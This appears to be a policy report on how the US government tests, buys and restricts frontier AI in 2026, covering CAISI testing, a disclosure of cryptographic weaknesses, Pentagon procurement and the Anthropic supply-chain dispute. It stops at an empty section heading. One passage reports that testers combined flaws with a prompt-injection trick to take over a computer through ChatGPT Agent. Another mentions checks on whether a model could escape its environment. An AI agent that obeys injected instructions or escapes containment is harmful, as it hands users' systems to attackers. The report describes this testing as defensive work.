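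The workshop set the questions that researchers must now address to join the programme. DARPA plans to revise them every six months, though results will take longer. Letting companies help choose research that the public pays for and they will use creates some conflict of interest, but DARPA can fairly reply that the gap would not exist if companies already had good reason to fund this work. The arrangement is harder to defend where the list goes beyond research. An enemy could corrupt systems that keep learning while in use by feeding them false data, but DARPA holds that the military benefits outweigh the risks. Possible suppliers helped to agree the list that contains this policy judgement.

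### Testing before release

Officials learn about unreleased models most directly through CAISI. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that allowed it to test major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. A developer gives testers access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards weakened so that they can see its full abilities, and the testers tell the developer what they find. They can do some of this work in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies may ask questions that are themselves secret.

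Government testing has made at least one product safer. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and could take over the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Officials can also use classified knowledge to improve a commercial product without disclosing the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a secure setting in 2024. Its experts then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building a weapon from those about topics such as medicine or power stations. Anthropic used the list to build a filter. In a test on several hundred invented questions,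 the filter caught about 95% of those related to weapons and raised no false alarms. It may miss more in practice, because real users may ask questions that the test writers did not think of.

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on testing for cyber abilities. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary of the order, it works in three stages:

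1. Agencies use classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can choose to give the government limited access to the model before release.
3. The developer and officials discuss which trusted partners should get the model early, so that they can repair their systems first.

The order also sets up a voluntary clearing house under the Treasury, where AI firms and infrastructure operators can confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

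The government therefore learns what a developer is willing to show it, and the developer learns whether its model counts as dangerous under a test the public cannot see. The choice of early partners also has commercial consequences. If one bank gets six weeks to repair its software and its competitor gets none, the first bank is safer for reasons unrelated to its skill. Published criteria would make such choices easier to defend.

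Some of the cooperation is more secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on undisclosed safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the government's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies offered ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue. Officials may have good reason to hide how a safeguard works, since an attacker could use the details. But when the firms that propose a safeguard also have contracts to protect, someone independent needs to check it. CAISI has become less suited to that role since its staff began answering informally to a White House office.

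Trump and six companies added a set of commitments, the White House Accord, on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. They include independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials cited the commitments within ten weeks, although courts cannot enforce a moral obligation.

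### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Websites, banks and software makers protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two very large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product takes far too long. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on this difficulty, and other common methods rely on a problem involving elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

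AI models became good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic methods during 2026, and at first Anthropic published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the day after the paper appeared.

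The later discoveries concerned cryptography that people already rely on. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the company and OpenAI said that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

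The public learned of this in stages. First, on 30 November, Anthropic published separate work on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. It had already shown the results to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who judged that they did not threaten cryptography in use. Many people later confused the lattice results with the secret ones, which the companies say are unrelated.

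On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that backed the faster move: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

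None of them identified the weak methods. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods that are not approved for such networks, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance did not say that anyone had broken them. NIST (2026) followed on 3 December with a short statement that expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old ones, but it did not name the weak methods either.

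The warnings also varied in tone. In its notice, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" from the discoveries and quantum computing together, which does not imply immediate danger, but many readers missed the distinction. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the agency had. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to change their methods quickly.

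Cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose as investors reacted before the facts were clear, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, both issued statements on 5 December, which the paper describes as a coordinated attempt to calm people. Clayton reminded the companies that they had promised in the White House Accord to act responsibly.

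A simple calculation shows why the missing details mattered. Suppose the best known attack on a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly the strength designers intend for a common 256-bit elliptic curve, and an attacker can carry out 10¹⁸ steps a second. If a new method cuts the work to 2¹¹⁰ steps, a cryptographer may call the curve broken, but breaking a single key would still take about 41 million years. At 2⁶⁴ steps, it would take 18 seconds. The companies and the government have not disclosed where between these extremes the real weakness lies.

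An attack that is years away can justify a warning now, because the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Suppose files must stay secret for ten years and their owner needs three years to change encryption methods. If an attack becomes practical in eight years, files sent just before the change will be exposed for the last five of their ten years.

Because of the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

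### Was the secrecy justified?

The finder of an ordinary software flaw privately tells the maker, who repairs it before anyone publishes the details. This doesn't work for a flaw in widely used mathematics, because thousands of organisations have to replace the method. That takes years, and a published attack could help criminals in the meantime. The companies therefore had a strong reason to withhold how the attack works and to tell the government first, since it could coordinate the response.

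Withholding the name of the affected method is harder to justify. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that without the name, people will panic and rush upgrades that need careful testing. He also shows how quickly outsiders began to guess. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a leading cryptographic software library, inferred an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves from the methods the NSA had told operators to remove. A source told Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, of an attack on one such curve, P-256.

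If these guesses are right, silence has hidden little from a capable foreign agency, but it has left a hospital's technical staff unsure what to replace first. Silence may have misdirected attackers if the guesses are wrong. An official confirmation would also help an attacker by showing where a long search was likely to succeed.

Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, and having NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government. The lattice papers suggest that this can work, because the outside group could explain the papers' limits as soon as Anthropic published. Reviewers of the secret findings could similarly state how urgent the danger was without describing the attack. In the one limited outside check so far, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the Americans, that the discovery was new and valid. But it is an allied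 intelligence body, so its confirmation will not satisfy people who distrust such agencies.

Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. The companies say that the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew, which only people with access to its secrets can answer. The agency's advice is weak evidence that it did not want to preserve a weakness for its own use. Everyone who follows the advice becomes harder to spy on, but once two companies had found the problem, the agency could no longer count on keeping it to itself.

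On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI research on cryptography, citing two people familiar with the matter in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, the rules would require clearances for sensitive work, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Its sources dated Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November, while The Information had reported OpenAI's on 30 November. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported the agency's denial in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

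A pause would give defenders time, but perhaps not enough. If a Chinese laboratory made the same discovery three to seven months later, in line with the estimated gap between the two countries' models, a pause would protect companies that finish changing their systems by mid-2027, but few of the agencies with deadlines in the 2030s. It would also stop researchers from finding out which other methods are weak. The two companies make a similar argument in their joint statement, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts said controls on research would harm national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

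The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the argument does not depend on that interest. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The government could restrict the publication of working attacks on methods in use and leave researchers free to look for and report weaknesses.

### Who depends on whom?

An agency is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials who learn about AI mainly from its makers may come to see problems as the makers do, and the makers decide what to tell them. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check. Competition offers some protection. Because both firms found weaknesses, either would have risked embarrassment by staying silent while the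 other reported.

The government also puts pressure on the firms. The agreements, the June order and the Accord are formally voluntary. But the government has restricted exports of one firm's models and declared that firm a supply chain risk, so a company may hesitate to refuse an informal request. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the companies argued publicly against limits on research. They were apparently willing to disagree with officials, even though they had reportedly paused the work in question.

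A clear legal duty to report dangerous findings, with a deadline and a named recipient, would reduce both problems, because firms could not choose what to mention and officials could not ask for more than the law allowed. The choice of recipient would matter a great deal, because the NSA would have a reason to use each new weakness if it received the reports first, while a civilian body such as NIST does not break codes. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign cryptographers and bind the remaining researchers to secrecy about the flaws that outsiders most need to understand.

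## How does the Pentagon buy frontier AI?

The Pentagon usually pays for access to a frontier AI model on computers it trusts, rather than acquiring the model itself. Deploying the model can take longer than signing the agreement. ChatGPT's delay in reaching GenAI.mil, from February to August 2026, included months of security testing.

### From commercial product to military network

A model normally goes through six stages, some of which overlap:

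1. **Need.** An office decides what job it wants done and finds money for it.
2. **Solicitation.** The office describes the problem publicly and invites firms to propose solutions.
3. **Prototype.** The chosen firm adapts its product, and a small group of staff try it.
4. **Security authorisation.** Specialists test the system, and a senior official formally accepts the remaining risk by granting an "authority to operate".
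5. **Hosting.** The developer or a cloud company installs the model on computers that are secure enough for the data.
6. **Wide use.** The Pentagon pays for licences and computing, trains its staff and repeats the security checks when the product changes.

The fourth and fifth stages took up much of the time between February and August. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official calling the preparation "arduous". Engineers had to find enough computing power, record each user's security conditions, assemble the data the model would draw on and anticipate what people would ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the protected environment, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape.

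The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level based on how sensitive its data are. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data". Levels 1 and 3 are no longer in use.

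An approval at one level does not carry over to the next. ChatGPT's Level 5 approval allows an officer to use it to draft a supply plan but not to summarise a secret cable. To offer the same model for secret work, the firm needs a separate installation on a classified network and another authorisation. Users of the most secret networks may therefore get new versions last.

### The contract forms

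An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. An agency normally has to let firms compete or explain in writing why only one is suitable. Losing bidders can protest to Congress's audit office.

An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules. Congress authorised the prototype version partly to attract firms that would not accept the usual accounting requirements. The agency and the firm negotiate almost every term. If the agency chose the firm competitively and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award it a production contract without another competition, so a small prototype agreement can be worth much more to the firm than the amount it pays.

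An agency can also get a model through another company that already has the necessary approvals. Claude came into wide use at the Pentagon because Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, which had approval for classified operations, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Companies like Palantir are called integrators because they combine other firms' products into one system. Agencies can also get models through cloud providers. By July 2025 they could use OpenAI's models at the highest classification level through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

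For routine office use, agencies can order from a catalogue that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates with suppliers. In September 2026, GSA added a discounted ChatGPT offer with usage-based pricing.

| Route | What the government can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Often only what other business customers see, unless the agency bargains for more | Uses and service standards, within the limits of the supplier's licence |
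| Other transaction agreement | Whatever it negotiates, which may include test results and technical data | Whatever it negotiates, with few standard protections if officials forget to ask |
| Cloud provider or integrator | Usually less, because the seller may not have built the model | Which model the seller supplies, though the agency comes to rely on the seller's own software |
| GSA catalogue | The standard product documents | The choice of product and the quantity |

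In guidance issued in October 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged a disadvantage of buying through an intermediary, which is that more information is generally available from sources closer to the model's original developer (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). If Palantir sells the Pentagon a system containing another firm's model, it may not know what data the developer used or which tests the model failed.

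None of these routes automatically gives the government the model's weights. In DefenseScoop's 2025 article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an Anthropic official said the firm does not share them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, said in the article that access to the weights would be "a big deal" because the government could then do far more than use the model. Even if a copy of the weights is stored in a secure data centre, the government may not have the right to inspect it.

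The government can still control the copy it uses, as it did with Anthropic's updates to Claude on classified networks. NSPM-11 makes this a general policy, under which agencies must ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can alter a system they depend on without their approval. According to a press report, Google's classified agreement goes further and requires the firm to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Reuters, in a story carried by MEXC, said it could not verify the report.

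### Why prototypes stall

Many military prototypes work but never become a programme of record, which is a long-term programme with its own money in the defence budget. Officials call the gap between prototype and programme of record the "valley of death".

The budget calendar is one cause of delay. If a prototype succeeds in July 2026, the Pentagon has normally already sent Congress its request for fiscal 2027. The next regular chance to ask for money is the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The firm therefore has to wait 15 months, or longer if Congress passes the budget late, because stopgap funding generally doesn't allow new programmes. Several newer versions of a frontier model may be released in that time.

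The Pentagon paid for its 2025 AI prototypes from research funds, which it generally can't spend on routine licences for thousands of staff. The office that runs a prototype is also often not the one that would use the product. If the Pentagon's AI office shows that a tool helps Army planners, the Army still has to cut something else to pay for it.

Some prototypes fail because the product isn't good enough. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine AI with augmented reality. The work did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to the weapons company Anduril, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

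Maven is a prototype that succeeded, beginning in 2017 as a pilot that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage and later becoming a programme of record. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. The system gave commanders one place to view data they already needed, and that use is easier to justify in a budget than a general-purpose assistant.

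Commercial AI is in some ways easier to buy than a new weapon, because it does not need a factory and an office can start with a few hundred subscriptions from its operating budget. But small purchases do not guarantee permanent funding or remove the need for security approval. The DIU's Bridge Program is meant to help smaller firms with both problems.

### The $200 million awards of July 2025

The Pentagon's AI office announced an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of AI agents for military and office work.

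The government's award notices and Anthropic's announcement call these contracts prototype other transaction agreements. DefenseScoop described them as indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the Pentagon would order work as needed, but the notices and announcement are better evidence. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option in all four.

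The Pentagon at first committed similarly small sums to OpenAI and the other three companies. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, records about $2 million for each of the four agreements, or $8 million in total. One is in the name of AIQ Phase LLC and is apparently the xAI award, since the other three name OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI's record had barely changed by 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the award. The Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the recorded potential value from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. OpenAI had received a larger commitment from a smaller agreement, a one-year deal for "AI platform training" signed in October 2025 with US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The deal was worth $3.5 million, and Cyber Command committed all of it.

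These records show that a firm can announce a $200 million defence deal long before the government has promised it even $3 million. They do not show everything the Pentagon pays for frontier AI, because they leave out classified orders and because a payment to Palantir or Microsoft may cover the use of another firm's model.

The CDAO has become the Super Intelligence Office. According to the announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), existing solicitations will continue, and firms can find the office's purchasing routes on a new website.

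### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single model family, Google's Gemini. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that much of the software they used had been built by military laboratories.

GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

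The figures for September conflict. On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had ever used the platform (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later Graham (2026) reported a higher number for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, which would have missed anyone who joined when the new models arrived. The two officials may also have counted differently.

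Most staff had tried the platform, but Mazol estimated that only about 500,000 people used generative AI "pretty much every day", which is 17% of the workforce.

On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to the platform. ChatGPT Mil runs separately from the public version and began with chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants. The Pentagon promised more features. Grok came from xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The original plan had also included Claude, but the dispute over military use kept it off.

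Having several models lets staff choose one that suits the task. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

Computing power may be the next limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the September conference, "We don't have the capacity". Stanley wants staff to match the model's size to the job, since a small model can fill in a form at a fraction of the cost of a large one. Demand will grow because the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, according to Mazol.

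### The May 2026 agreements

The Pentagon announced its main agreements for classified work on 1 May 2026. The eight firms are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which joined later that day. Anthropic was not among them. The eight agreed to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

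The announcement gave no prices, delivery dates or contract terms, and did not make clear what each firm would supply. OpenAI and Google develop leading models, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are more important to the Pentagon as owners of secure clouds, and Nvidia is best known for chips. The eight suppliers therefore do not provide eight interchangeable frontier models. If two models run in the same company's data centre, a failure there could disable both.

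The eight firms included Reflection, a start-up that had not publicly released a model. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked what criteria Reflection had met, whether all eight firms had accepted the same terms, and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of their models (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon may have seen unreleased work that justified choosing Reflection, but outsiders can't judge the choice without knowing the criteria.

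The Pentagon says that buying from several firms prevents "vendor lock", which is dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace. Its move away from Claude is some evidence that it can switch. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so Michael had a reason to describe the change favourably.

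Even so, about a tenth of the classified work still depended on Anthropic six months after the Pentagon had labelled the firm a supply chain risk. Such a delay is tolerable in peacetime but could be serious in a war. The switch also left Palantir in place, because its software connects the models to military data. The department was becoming more dependent on Palantir even as it made the models easier to replace. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Palantir’s no-bid pipeline just got bigger* that in August Pentagon officials issued a $244 million memo that bypassed the usual justification for buying from a single source and urged agencies to find ways to work with Palantir.

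### The order to buy faster

Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to review and update how they buy AI. The new procedures had to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors" and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff.

There is no public evidence that they met the deadline. The memorandum did not require them to publish the result, so they may have finished a review privately. But a firm that wanted to sell the Pentagon a model in early December could not cite a new procedure issued under section 4(a).

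The Pentagon did publish guidance on buying AI on 20 October, 17 days after the deadline, but its purpose was to carry out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The guidance gives buyers standard wording for solicitations and contracts, and tells them to collect enough information to check that a model complies. This may be useful, but it adds paperwork and does not make purchases faster.

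The Army's Project Gatekeeper is closer to the aim of section 4(a). It went live on 23 October to speed up security approval of vendors' software, and the Army plans to have frontier models help with the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The project covers only one military service, and security approval is only one of the six stages.

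The models added to GenAI.mil in August are also consistent with the order, though work on ChatGPT had begun four months before Trump signed it. ChatGPT's long wait suggests that new purchasing rules may not be enough, because a faster contract would have saved little time if engineers still needed months to build and test the secure version.

Other parts of NSPM-11 make section 4(a) harder to carry out. Agencies had to submit standard methods for testing AI by the same 3 October deadline, so they had to redesign their purchasing before they knew what the tests would require. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of no more than a year. This could leave agencies with fewer advanced models to choose from.

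### Speed and oversight

Supporters of faster buying argue that waiting also has risks. Michael points out that the leading model can change every month, so a slow buyer will often give its forces an inferior one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the Washington Examiner that access to the new systems was "long overdue". Shanahan said in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models without permission. An approved model is safer than an unapproved one, even if its testing is incomplete.

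Toh and Ayoub accept that AI could be useful to the armed forces, but argue that oversight has not kept up. Congress and the public often can't find out which systems the Pentagon is buying, whether they work or how it ensures that their use is lawful. Because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check them. They also find that spending increasingly goes to a handful of firms, whose leaders have gained influence over the rules for buying and testing their own products.

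The report is right to complain about secrecy. Two months after it appeared, the Pentagon announced the classified agreements without publishing their terms. The report's spending estimate is less firm. It suggests that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion, but its examples include the $22 billion ceiling for the Army headsets and $25 billion for a missile defence shield, only part of which is AI. Much of its evidence of harm also comes from drones and targeting systems in Ukraine and Gaza, so it is of little use in judging a chatbot that drafts travel forms.

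Speed and oversight conflict most directly in testing. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop whether it had tested the four firms' models before the 2025 awards. An official said it would assess the risks during prototyping, which is reasonable, since prototypes are partly meant to show whether a product works. But Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She also warned that small errors in administrative work can build up and affect military decisions.

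The Pentagon could publish the terms of its agreements, the money it has committed and a summary of its test results without slowing purchases much. It would have to keep some details secret, but it has not explained how publishing a price or a standard clause would help an enemy.

Congress may require more reporting, though not to the public. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would make firms with AI deals worth $100 million or more tell the Pentagon about security incidents and about weaknesses or worrying behaviour in their models. Each of the 2025 agreements would meet that threshold if it refers to a deal's ceiling, but a $2 million award would fall far short if it refers to money committed.

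## Who decides how the military may use a firm's AI?

AI developers usually sell access to a model under a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with it. For several years the leading firms' policies ruled out much military work. The Pentagon now wants its AI contracts to include a clause allowing "any lawful use" of a model. The clause matters only where the law permits a use that the firm would forbid. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about two such uses, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

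### How firms relaxed their own rules

In 2018, after staff objected to its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed things it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The change did not commit Google to making weapons, but employees and customers could no longer check a particular contract against an explicit list of what the company had ruled out.

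Other firms had loosened their limits on military use earlier. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or harm people. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

Anthropic also loosened its terms. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

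A firm's leaders can change its policy whenever they choose, so the policy is a weak guarantee to the public. A policy can still affect a customer, as when Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

### Anthropic's two limits

Lethal autonomous warfare means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet do this reliably. If a system examined 10,000 vehicles a day and wrongly marked one in a thousand as hostile, it would make ten mistakes a day. An officer checking each target would catch some of them, but if the system fired by itself, every mistake could become an attack.

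Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to mass surveillance for a different reason. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency may lawfully hold or buy records of where people travel, what they purchase and whom they contact. Analysts could once study only a few people that closely, but with a capable model, an agency could combine these lawfully obtained records into a profile of almost everyone.

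Better models would weaken the first objection, because a sufficiently reliable system might make fewer mistakes than a soldier, but they would strengthen the second. The case for one limit therefore does not depend on the case for the other, although the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over them as a pair.

Both limits were terms of a contract and were not built into the military's access to the model. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The government version recorded how risky each request seemed, but Anthropic could not read the record and the software could not block anything. If an officer had broken the rules on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the Pentagon.

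### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft wording by email from December until early March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred. But two episodes worried officials. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to phone them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports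 identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The telephone call is the stronger complaint. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack, and the offer of exceptions suggests that Anthropic had not fully considered how its limits would work in combat. The question about the raid is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop its AI from being used in the raid, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

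Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was necessary.

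Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

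Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline at the start of September.

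Civilian agencies acted faster. The Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration were among those that cut off Claude within days. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of working with it.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, covers sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader.

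| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
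| Result for Anthropic | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August | Judges upheld the designation on 25 September |

The early rulings also went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

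The section 3252 label was narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the label would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for commercial work, or even as a general tool for writing software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website.

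### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

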